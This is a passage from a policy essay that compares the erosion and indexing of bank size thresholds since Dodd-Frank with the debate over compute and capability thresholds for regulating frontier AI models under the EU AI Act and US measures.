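Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, calculated that the package would lower capital requirements by 3% for most banks above $100 billion that are not among the very largest, or by 5.2% with planned changes to the stress tests. For the global systemically important banks, he put the total reduction at 6%, or $60 billion, after also including a recently relaxed leverage rule. A Fed official estimated a much smaller reduction for the whole industry, $20 billion to $21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals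 lower bank capital across the board*. That estimate excluded the stress test changes and the leverage rule, and it counted only common equity, a narrower measure of capital than Barr used for his $60 billion figure. Bowman argued that the changes would make regulation more efficient and help banks support economic growth without making them unsafe.

One disputed technical change in the 2026 proposal involves a large policy choice. The biggest banks must hold extra capital according to a score, part of which reflects their short-term wholesale funding, which can disappear quickly in a panic. The Fed intended this part to make up 20% of the total, but it has made up about 30% because the banks relied on such funding more than the Fed had expected. The proposal would bring the share back to 20%. Its supporters can call that recalibration, since it restores the weight the Fed originally chose.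 Barr replied that if the banks rely more heavily on risky funding, the original problem was bigger than the Fed thought, and the extra capital is serving its purpose. Barr has the better argument under the definition of erosion used here, because the proposal would leave less capital behind the same funding risk.

Supervision has become lighter too. Barr says the Fed has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. In August 2026 two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A month later the Fed finalized its stress-test changes, which include averaging results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Fed should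 finalize the capital rules before the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

One part of the March package would make the rules stricter by requiring banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets to count unrealized losses on many of their securities when they calculate their capital. Silicon Valley Bank was allowed to leave out such losses. Barr has wanted this change since 2023 and supports it.

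For the cycle theory, the striking part of the retreat is its speed, and Dagher's survey evidence suggests one reason for it. Losses from the 2023 failures fell mainly on the deposit insurance fund, which banks pay for, and no deep recession followed, so most voters had little to be angry about or to forget.

### The argument applied to AI

Coffee and Dagher wrote about finance, but much of their reasoning also applies to AI. Duties above a compute threshold fall on a few wealthy developers, while the benefits of safer models are spread across everyone. A count of training operations is even harder for voters to picture than a bank's assets. Cheap and capable AI could also have the effect that easy credit has in Coffee's account, because businesses, workers and governments that want the technology have a reason to side with its makers.

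Dodd-Frank followed a crisis in which millions of people lost jobs or homes, yet its bank threshold lasted only eight years. No AI disaster on that scale preceded the EU's AI Act. France and Germany soon pushed for a higher compute threshold, and the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties before they applied. On this argument, AI thresholds should weaken faster than bank thresholds did, because no one remembers a catastrophe that would make them politically risky to attack. Strong rules would then come only after a disaster, which is a bad way to manage a technology whose worst failures might be irreversible.

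This is a serious argument, but it leaves out half of the original theory, because AI has had no crisis for people to forget. Only Olson's point about organized and unorganized interests is left, and that point alone makes it hard to explain why lawmakers passed the rules at all. One possible answer is that public attention partly took the place of a crisis. EU negotiators added the systemic-risk tier in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Lawmakers may also have good reason to loosen a threshold they set as a precaution if they then see less harm than they feared.

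In 2018 Coffee thought EU rules were better protected from lobbying than American ones, because no single party or election can redirect the whole Union. The early pressure on the AI Act suggests that this protection is weaker than he hoped, though he allowed that Europe might be at an earlier point on the same curve as the United States.

### Objections and the reply

Proponents of this theory can too easily treat every relaxation as evidence for it. They can attribute any increase in a threshold to lobbying and any decrease to fear after a crisis. But neither the timing of a change nor the identity of the people who asked for it can show whether it is erosion or recalibration. For example, Silicon Valley Bank wanted a threshold above $50 billion, but so did Barney Frank and Daniel Tarullo.

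Yale law professor Roberta Romano instead focuses on how the rules were made. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, she blames the law's costly implementation on its political origins. If laws written during a crisis are badly made, much of the later loosening corrects their flaws.

Rules drawn up after the same crisis have also fared differently. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared US banking with asset management between 2008 and 2018 and found that strictness varied between the two sectors as well as over time. James attributes this to the regulators, particularly their ideas about what regulation is for and their concern for their reputations. Fading public memory of the crisis cannot easily explain why the two sectors differed over the same decade.

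Coffee concedes that a bank threshold of $50 billion was probably too low, though he adds that $250 billion may be too high. He also concedes that a 2002 law passed after a series of accounting scandals imposed excessive audit costs on small companies. He replies that such flaws get fixed quickly because the firms that bear the costs are well organized. No equally organized group tells lawmakers when to stop loosening the rules. The bank threshold rose fivefold in eight years, far more than the economy grew, which is consistent with his argument.

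The theory also has a testable implication, that rules should survive best where the public can connect them to a failure it remembers. The 2026 capital package fits this fairly well. Regulators proposed to tighten the treatment of unrealized losses, which many people associate with Silicon Valley Bank, while loosening formulas that few people outside banking could name. But this is one case, and officials may have judged the first change necessary and the others harmless.

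Coffee proposes a permanent watchdog for systemic risk. The president would appoint its first members, who would then choose their own successors, and the industry would fund it through a compulsory levy. It would comment publicly on proposed rules and might be able to delay weak ones for up to a year. Dagher cites the economist Alan Blinder, who argues instead that if rules decay, lawmakers may be right to make them stricter than necessary at the start. By that reasoning, even a $50 billion threshold that was too low for 2010 could have been a sensible starting point. Dagher also cites the opposite concern, that visibly excessive rules provoke the backlash that destroys them.

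## The view that raising a threshold corrects an outdated number

Coffee sees a higher threshold as something the industry wins once the public stops paying attention, but Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, sees it as an overdue update. In *Modernizing Financial Regulation*, Bowman (2026) complained that fixed thresholds are not adjusted for growth and inflation, so banks face more and more regulation even when their risks have not changed.

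### Why a fixed number becomes stricter

A hypothetical bank that had $80 billion in assets in late 2019 and then grew exactly as fast as the US economy would have had about $113 billion by late 2025. It would have crossed the $100 billion threshold and come under stricter rules, even though its share of the economy hadn't changed and neither Congress nor the Fed had decided that it had become more dangerous.

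Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller*, puts the principle most clearly. Waller, a Fed governor, argues that a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy, so its assets in dollars mean little on their own. His example is Bank of America, which he describes as the largest bank in the world in 1930, with $6 billion in assets. A bank of that size is now a community bank. (The date is probably wrong, since Bank of America reached that rank only in the 1940s, but the argument does not depend on it.)

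Regulators accepted the principle when they wrote the 2019 tailoring rule, and said they would review its thresholds periodically. In February 2026, thirteen Republican senators reminded them of this in *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (Scott, Crapo and colleagues, 2026). The senators pointed out that the thresholds had not moved and asked for a one-time increase followed by automatic adjustments. Mike Crapo was the chief sponsor of the 2018 Act.

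An outdated threshold causes practical problems for banks and supervisors. Banks say that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), an account of a Reuters report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. Banking Dive reported that a J.P. Morgan analyst told clients U.S. Bancorp had been selling assets to delay reaching $700 billion. Supervisors also have to divide their time among more banks, leaving less for those that worry them most.

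The industry benefits from this argument and has pushed it hard. More than 50 bank trade groups asked regulators for higher thresholds in July 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes indexing thresholds, rescinds Biden ILC rule*. But the drift is a matter of arithmetic and would occur without any lobbying.

### Inflation, GDP or bank assets

Indexing replaces occasional decisions with a formula:

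new threshold = old threshold × (index now ÷ index when the threshold was set)

How much an indexed threshold rises depends heavily on the index. *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a 2025 rule from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), compares two indexes over three decades. Nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, rose by 299%, while the CPI-W, which tracks the prices that urban wage earners and clerical workers pay, rose by 111%. A $10 billion threshold set at the start of that period would have grown to about $40 billion if indexed to GDP, but only to about $21 billion if indexed to the CPI-W.

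The FDIC chose consumer prices. It reasoned that many of its rules are meant for banks above a certain size, however large the economy is, so a bank that outgrows inflation has become bigger for the purposes of those rules. Statisticians also publish GDP figures with a delay and often revise them. GDP and prices can diverge when the economy stagnates and inflation is high.

Waller finds it hard to see why the price of groceries should decide how a bank is regulated. Housing, transport and food make up about half of the CPI-W, which excludes the machinery and software that banks help firms to buy. A price index also requires many technical choices about what to include and how to weight each item, whereas GDP is a simple sum.

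The American Bankers Association first preferred a different measure, the total assets of the banking industry. Mondres and Carney (2025) argued in *The best way to index supervisory thresholds* that this would track the industry more closely than prices or GDP. They acknowledged that it would not capture the growth of less regulated firms outside banking, and might encourage that growth. By September 2026 the association had moved towards using GDP to keep thresholds in proportion to the economy (Mondres 2026, *End the static around bank asset thresholds*).

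Bank assets have a more serious flaw as an index. Most banks' balance sheets grow together in a lending boom, so the threshold would rise just as the danger did. GDP rises in booms too, but usually by less. GDP is the best of these measures for rules that protect financial stability, because a larger economy can absorb a larger failure. The FDIC's choice is easier to defend for rules about the soundness of individual banks.

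### How much of each increase growth can explain

US nominal GDP grew from about $15.0 trillion in 2010 to about $20.7 trillion in 2018. Indexing the original Dodd-Frank threshold to it gives:

$50 billion × (20.7 ÷ 15.0) = $69 billion

Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. Indexing it to GDP would have raised it by only $19 billion, to $69 billion, so the threshold Congress chose was more than three and a half times as high. If GDP had kept growing at the same pace, an indexed threshold would have reached $250 billion in about 2050.

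So the argument from growth cannot justify the 2018 change. Defenders of the change must argue separately that $50 billion was far too low from the start. Even the $100 billion threshold that Tarullo suggested in 2014 would have grown to just under $120 billion by 2018.

The table repeats the calculation for two newer changes by the FDIC. The indexed amounts are rounded estimates based on official figures for prices, GDP and the assets of insured banks.

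| Threshold and period | Indexed to consumer prices | Indexed to GDP | Indexed to bank assets | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion for enhanced prudential standards, 2010–2018 | $57 billion | $69 billion | $67 billion | $250 billion (law) |
| $1 billion for audits of internal controls, 2005–2025 | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion | $5 billion (final rule) |
| $50 billion for resolution plans filed with the FDIC, 2012–2025 | $71 billion | $97 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion (proposal) |

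The audit rule's $1 billion threshold is a good example of drift. Mondres and Carney report that it covered 7% of banks in 2005 and nearly a quarter by the end of 2024. If it had risen with the industry's assets, it would have covered 10%. But the FDIC raised it to $5 billion, more than double what any of the indexes would give. The FDIC cited inflation, but said it also wanted to concentrate the audit rules on the banks that pose the greatest potential risk to the insurance fund. That may be a sensible policy, but it is a new decision about which banks need auditing and goes well beyond restoring the old one.

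The proposed threshold for resolution plans is close to what adjusting for GDP growth would give. It is much higher than adjusting for inflation would give, although the FDIC plans to use inflation for later adjustments.

### Applying recent growth to today's bank thresholds

Nominal GDP has grown by 41.8% since the Fed last set its tailoring thresholds in 2019, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, an analysis that the trade publication Risk.net produced after Bowman suggested GDP indexing in January 2026. That growth would move the main lines as follows:

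- $100 billion, where Category IV begins, would become $142 billion.
- $250 billion, the size test for Category III, would become $355 billion.
- $700 billion, the size test for Category II, would become $993 billion.

Risk.net calculated that Synchrony, a credit card lender, and Flagstar, a regional bank, would fall below the lowest threshold, and that five banks would leave Category III. By June, Walker (2026) listed Deutsche Bank's US arm and American Express among the biggest beneficiaries in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*. Flagstar is an awkward example for supporters of the change because, under its earlier name, New York Community Bancorp, it had to raise about $1 billion from outside investors in March 2024 after losses on property loans.

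For other banks, the main benefit would be room to grow. 证券时报 names U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist as the banks closest to $700 billion. Western Alliance and Zions could grow beyond $100 billion without facing every requirement that now applies there, and Pinnacle Financial Partners, which is already above that line, might be exempt from some of them. This could also lead to more mergers. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and savings institutions in ten years. Critics of consolidation expect less competition and more systemic risk if mergers increase.

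The Fed cannot make all of these changes alone, because the 2018 Act sets some of the thresholds. A bank with $300 billion would remain under section 165 even if the Fed raised its own Category III threshold to $355 billion, though the Fed could apply lighter versions of the standards. The Fed has more freedom over requirements that it added itself, such as the capital planning and liquidity rules for banks just above $100 billion and the whole $700 billion tier.

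Even with GDP as the agreed index, the result depends on the starting date. The J.P. Morgan analyst measured growth from the end of 2018 and got 49%, which would put the Category III line above $370 billion. In September 2026, Reuters reported figures of about $150 billion for the lower line and $960 billion for the top one, which are increases of 50% and 37%. Rounding may explain some of the gap, but a single index applied from a single date would raise both lines by the same percentage.

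### What was final by December 2026

The FDIC's final indexing rule took effect on 1 January 2026. Travis Hill, who leads the agency, had argued for it the previous summer in *Proposal to Update and Index Audit and Reporting Requirements* (Hill, 2025), warning that static thresholds fall steadily in real terms and so bring more banks under the rules. Most of the thresholds the rule covers will now rise with the CPI-W every two years, starting in October 2027, or sooner if inflation exceeds 8%. They will not fall when prices do, although the FDIC will wait for prices to recover before raising them again. The rule does not change the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds.

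The other US measures were still plans in early December.

- **Resolution plans.** In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to raise the threshold for these plans from $50 billion to $100 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 48 to 32, according to KPMG (2026). It took comments until the end of August. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC proposes overhaul of resolution planning rule for insured depository institutions* dates an adjustment of the new line to October 2030.
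- **Deposit insurance fees.** On the same day the FDIC proposed to treat banks as small for this purpose up to $30 billion in assets instead of $10 billion. Seay (2026) reports that 76 banks would move to the small-bank method.
- **The Fed's thresholds.** Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that the Fed planned to raise the sizes at which tougher standards begin. On 1 December the Fed was still developing the proposal, which would adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). It would cover only rules that the Fed writes alone. The LCR is a joint rule with other regulators, so changing its thresholds would need their agreement.
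- **Bills in Congress.** H.R. 6553 would make regulators review the thresholds in their section 165 rules against GDP every five years, according to the text at Bill Sponsor. The House Financial Services Committee has approved it. The full House passed a broader bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act, by 270 votes to 155 in July, with 56 Democrats in favour, as Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Main Street Capital Access Act with Bipartisan Support* (2026) records. Mondres says this bill sets up a process for updating thresholds but does not prescribe one index. It then went to the Senate, where Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, put forward a separate indexing bill in September, according to Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*.

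Britain has moved faster. In February 2025 the government raised the size at which a bank must separate its retail business from its riskier activities, from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits. The UK economy had grown by more than that 40% since Parliament legislated for the separation in 2013. In July 2025 the Bank of England announced a larger increase in the threshold for its rules on the extra debt that absorbs losses when a bank fails. The rules had normally begun to apply when a bank had between £15 billion and £25 billion in assets, and from January 2026 the range became £25 billion to £40 billion. Both ends rose by at least 60%, while the economy had grown by a little over 40% since the Bank set the original range in 2016.

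### How indexing can hide a reduction

Indexing a threshold preserves the coverage that existed on the starting date. The senators and the Fed start from 2019, after Congress and the Fed had loosened the rules, so they treat the looser rules as the original intent. If the first Dodd-Frank threshold of $50 billion, set in 2010, had been indexed to GDP, it would be a little over $100 billion today, almost exactly where Category IV now begins. Raising that line to $142 billion would be recalibration by the 2019 standard but erosion by the 2010 standard, because it would release banks that the indexed 2010 threshold would still cover.

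Congress replaced the 2010 standard in 2018, and regulators should follow the current law. That is a good reason for the Fed to start from 2019, but it does not show that the released banks pose less risk than Congress saw in them in 2010.

Regulators can also combine an adjustment for growth with cuts unrelated to growth. The FDIC's proposal on resolution plans would end its judgements on whether a bank's plan is credible and the enforcement powers attached to them. It would also drop long analyses of how a failure might unfold. Compliance Alliance reports that the FDIC has already excused every covered bank from filing in October 2026 and in 2027. Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) describes the proposal as a sharp retreat from a regime that the FDIC had expanded after the bank failures of 2023. A bank with $200 billion in assets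 is far from the new threshold, but it would face much lighter duties.

Indexing can change the largest banks' capital requirements by billions of dollars. The Federal Reserve sets these banks' capital surcharge using a score, which it calculates by multiplying measures of size and activity by fixed coefficients. Because some of those measures are in dollars, economic growth alone raises the score. In March 2026 the Fed proposed a one-time cut to the coefficients and yearly indexing to GDP after that. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, from the Financial Services Forum, the lobby group for the largest US banks, puts the average surcharge at 2.7% now and 2.3% under the proposal. The group would prefer to adjust for all growth since 2012, which would lower the surcharge to 1.7%. At those rates, the surcharge for a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would fall from $27 billion to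 $23 billion under the Fed's plan, or to $17 billion under the group's.

Barr complained that the March package would lower capital, partly through a correction that cancels out growth in risk. Indexing to GDP is easier to defend, because it offsets only the growth a bank shares with the economy. A bank's score still rises if the bank grows faster than GDP.

Bowman has a fair reply to the complaint about lower capital. When the Fed created the surcharge in 2015, it promised to adjust the coefficients so that economic growth would not unduly raise the scores, but it didn't do so for a decade. Some of the capital that banks would no longer have to hold is therefore capital that the Fed never meant to require. But other things besides the economy changed in that decade, and regulators who remove an accidental increase still need to ask whether the extra protection has become useful. Otherwise,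 they are relying on an old forecast of how much capital banks would need over what they have learned since.

### The case for raising the EU's compute threshold

The same reasoning applies to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the pressure to raise it builds much faster because training compute grows far more quickly than any economy. This threshold could be indexed to the compute used to train the leading models. As an invented example, if the largest training run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP when lawmakers set the threshold, and the largest run later used 5 × 10^26, keeping the threshold at one fifth of the largest run would mean raising it to 10^26.

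Supporters of a higher threshold have different reasons. France and Germany want to spare local companies the cost of the rules, a reason that would apply even if the threshold were up to date. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models, have also argued for a higher threshold. Bengio is known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, so people can support a higher threshold without wanting weaker rules. If dozens of ordinary models cross the threshold, the AI Office has less time for the few at the frontier. The Act links the tier to the most advanced models, which supports this reading.

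When a threshold is indexed to the frontier, a handful of companies determine the index, a weakness that GDP indexing mostly avoids. One developer that trained an enormous model could raise the threshold for all its competitors, even if their models had become no safer. Averaging several leading models would reduce the problem, but a spending race among their developers would still raise the threshold.

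The comparison with banks is weakest on harm. A $142 billion bank today is about as large a share of the economy as a $100 billion bank was in 2019, and the economy can now absorb a larger failure. But an older AI model becomes less dangerous only if defences improve, and they improve unevenly. Better models can help programmers find and fix the software flaws that an older model could exploit. They do much less to protect people from a pathogen that an older model could help someone make, because vaccines and hospital beds take years to provide. An index based on training compute would raise the threshold at the same rate for both dangers.

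## The view that a single number is the wrong test

Indexing a threshold to the economy or to the largest training runs helps little if assets and compute are poor guides to danger. On this third view, Congress's choice between $50 billion and $250 billion mattered less than its choice to measure size at all. People hold this view for opposite reasons. Bowman, who wants lighter rules for many banks, complained in January 2026 that a fixed asset level does not account for a bank's activities, business model and risk profile, Banking Dive reported. Several critics of compute thresholds make a similar complaint because they worry that dangerous models will escape oversight.

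### Scoring a bank on more than its size

Regulators already use a more detailed test for the very largest banks. In 2011 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed on a score with five categories, each worth 20%.

- Size is the bank's total exposures, which include commitments such as undrawn loans as well as its assets.
- Interconnectedness covers what the bank owes to other financial firms, what they owe to it, and the securities it has issued.
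- Substitutability concerns services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere. The indicators are payments, custody (holding securities safely for investors) and underwriting.
- Complexity covers privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities that the bank trades or may sell.
- Cross-border activity is the bank's claims and debts in other countries.

Regulators score a bank on twelve indicators. As the Office of Financial Research's *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017) explains, they divide the bank's figure for each indicator by the total for a panel of 75 banks, then combine the resulting shares into a single score in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important.

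In an invented example, the whole panel of banks has exposures of $80 trillion. An ordinary lender with $400 billion has 0.5% of the total, or 50 basis points, and a custody bank with $160 billion has 0.2%, or 20 basis points.

| Category | Lender ($400 billion) | Custody bank ($160 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 | 20 |
| Interconnectedness | 20 | 30 |
| Substitutability | 10 | 200 |
| Complexity | 15 | 20 |
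| Cross-border activity | 5 | 30 |
| Score (average of the five) | 20 | 60 |

The custody bank is less than half the lender's size but scores three times as high, because investors worldwide would struggle to replace it. A $250 billion size threshold would cover the lender and miss the custody bank. In a real example from the end of 2015, Northern Trust scored 56 and Capital One, which was nearly three times as large, scored 20.

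The Office of Financial Research published this analysis while Congress was debating the $50 billion threshold. The office wanted regulators to use a modified version of the score to choose which banks below the global group should face enhanced standards. European regulators were already doing something similar. By 2016 they had identified 173 "other systemically important institutions" and required 131 of them to hold extra capital.

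However, a score would not have protected the coverage that Congress was about to cut. Labonte and Perkins list scores for 34 banks, and half of them had fewer than 15 points. Two Federal Reserve researchers, Wayne Passmore and Alexander von Hafften, had argued that a threshold of 130 was too high and suggested 52. Even that threshold would have added only Northern Trust to the eight global banks, so it would have released more banks than the 2018 Act did. Covering the regional banks would have required a much lower threshold, and Labonte and Perkins found no obvious place to set one. They also pointed out that the score measures a bank's importance to the world, which may be the wrong measure for a bank whose failure would mainly hurt Americans.

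Size also largely determines the score. Six of the eight US banks on the global list are the country's six largest. The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017) concluded that size accounts for most of a bank's designation, though the other criteria catch some banks that size alone would miss. The case for the score is therefore strongest for unusual firms such as custody banks.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

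For AI, the most detailed critique comes from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data and training methods let developers get better performance from the same amount of compute, and small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

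That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because parameters are only one factor in training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as many tokens as a 176-billion-parameter model uses the same amount of compute. Hooker's stronger argument is that a model can perform better if it does more computation while answering a question, which a threshold for training compute does not measure.

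Hooker also doubts that anyone knows where to set the threshold. Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will have. None of the policies that adopted a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations justified the choice. Some harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorized private data, do grow with scale, but they already appear in models far below either threshold. And if a law does not specify exactly how to count operations, developers can choose a method that keeps their models below the threshold.

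Hooker instead proposes ranking each year's models on an index of several measures and examining the top 5% to 10%. The index could include tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. This threshold would adjust itself and would always cover some models that people are using. But its reach would depend on how many models developers release. With 200 models a year it would cover 10 to 20, and with 2,000 it would cover 100 to 200, even if the number of dangerous models had not changed. A model could also drop out of the top group because better ones had appeared, while remaining just as dangerous.

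### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, replied to Hooker in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and conceded much of the criticism. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to make it more capable, which tends to make it riskier. Each of these relationships is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

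They disagree with Hooker about the purpose of the threshold. They would use compute only to identify which models deserve a closer look, then use tests of those models to determine which protections the developer needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it automatically triggers should be.

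Compute suits the first stage because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no finished model to test. Companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer cannot cut compute very far without making the model worse. Larger training runs also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing power costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so the smallest developers would rarely reach either threshold.

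This responds well to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since their developers would mainly bear the cost of notifying the regulator and testing the model. It does little about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler acknowledged this danger but expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

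They read the EU AI Act as broadly following their scheme, because its compute threshold is only a presumption. But the law seems to require more of compute than they do. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that introduces the law, calls for thresholds to be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for judging risk.

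For a model below the threshold, the Commission can make an individual decision using the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*. These include:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, training time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images;
- its results on benchmarks and other tests of capability, including how autonomous it is and how easily it learns new tasks;
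- its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users.

The annex gives no weights or passing mark, so people outside the Commission cannot work out for themselves whether a model qualifies, although they can calculate a bank's Basel score. The Commission can also change the criteria by delegated act. In October 2025 its research centre published six outside studies on classifying models, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of reach as a criterion (European Commission, 2025).

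### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office soon afterwards, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan say they think the law should cover companies. Their sample wording would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier.

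Critics of compute thresholds point mainly to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of o1's improvement came from a new kind of training and from extra computation when answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Training compute is also getting harder to count. Regulators would have to decide, for instance, whether to include compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that failed.

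A threshold for individual models also misses dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, where an internal lapse can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

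This argument is persuasive about what the duties should cover, but less so about who should have them. A $1 billion spending test is still a single number, and a developer that spends $900 million could train a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because leading companies change more slowly than their models. They may be right, but US bank law also regulates companies, and Congress still raised its threshold fivefold in eight years.

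### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A regulator could try to avoid proxies by testing what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if the law applied only to models known to have them. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for a capability-based alternative to the compute threshold but accepts compute for now. It explains that models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks and that testers lack standard methods, so companies would be unsure whether a law that relied fully on benchmarks covered them.

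The US government nevertheless adopted a capability test in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for defining a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify (Federal Register, 2026). Government testing reduces the problem of developers who would rather not know what their models can do, but the order's framework for working with developers is voluntary.

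Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would move to capability tests more slowly. The group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would first cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

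### Whether flexible tests erode less

A flexible test has a clear advantage when technology changes quickly. If a new training method halves the compute that a dangerous model needs, a regulator who judges capabilities can cover the model at once, while one with only a fixed threshold must first change the threshold. But this flexibility also lets a regulator reduce coverage without a public decision. Congress had to hold a recorded vote to raise the bank threshold, the Budget Office published an estimate of the consequences, and anyone could count the banks that the change would release.

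The US cyber benchmark has none of these protections. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the order leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that classification may let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. If the NSA raised the threshold so that half as many models qualified, outsiders would probably not find out. Secrecy can also hide stricter oversight. ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to get a particular result, but it is harder to justify keeping the number of covered models secret.

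Flexible powers can also weaken through disuse. The Office of Financial Research observed in 2017 that the Federal Reserve could identify more US banks as systemically important but had not done so. Technical details can weaken a formula too. The Basel score caps the substitutability category, and by the office's figures, Bank of New York Mellon would have scored about 227 at the end of 2015 without the cap, instead of 160. The bank was on the global list either way, but a higher score can mean a higher capital requirement. The 2026 dispute over the weight of short-term funding was similarly technical.

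Outsiders can check a score only if they can get the data. Labonte and Perkins used the Basel score but could not reliably reproduce the Fed's version, which includes short-term funding, because part of it relied on data from supervisors. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness because many AI developers do not disclose their training compute, whereas banks publish their assets every quarter. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 only one model available in the EU had an official figure above 10^25 operations. For others, including GPT-4, they had to rely on estimates. A compute threshold is therefore easier to check than a secret benchmark, but much harder to check than a bank's size.

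ARI's plan has an unusual safeguard against quiet loosening. The regulator could not let safety margins fall below those it had already set, or remove a category of risk that Congress had written into the law. This would preserve the strength of the duties, but the regulator could still apply them to fewer companies by raising the compute threshold or adopting a narrow definition of a frontier model. To guard against that, the law would also need to make the regulator publish its reasons whenever a change releases a developer or a model from the duties.

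### Cliff effects

A single threshold also creates a cliff effect, in which a tiny increase in size brings a large increase in duties. Suppose that crossing $100 billion costs a bank $30 million a year and that the bank earns 1% on its assets. If it grows from $99.5 billion to $101 billion, it earns another $15 million a year but pays $30 million in new costs. It would break even only at $102.5 billion, so it does better to stop growing, or to merge with another bank and end up well above that size. According to Labonte and Perkins, Keith Noreika, then the acting head of a US bank regulator, argued that asset thresholds therefore discouraged mid-sized banks from competing with the largest.

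AI developers can stay under a threshold more easily. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations could drop 5% of the training data and finish just under the EU threshold, probably with little loss of quality. Large cuts in compute do make a model worse, as Heim and Koessler argue, but a developer close to the threshold needs only a small cut.

Lawmakers can make the cliff smaller by using several tiers. If the bank in the example faced $10 million of new costs at each of $100 billion, $150 billion and $200 billion, it would need only $1 billion of growth to cover each increase. The four categories in the Fed's 2019 rule work roughly like this. But more tiers mean more numbers to keep up to date and more places where a regulator can lighten the duties without moving any threshold.

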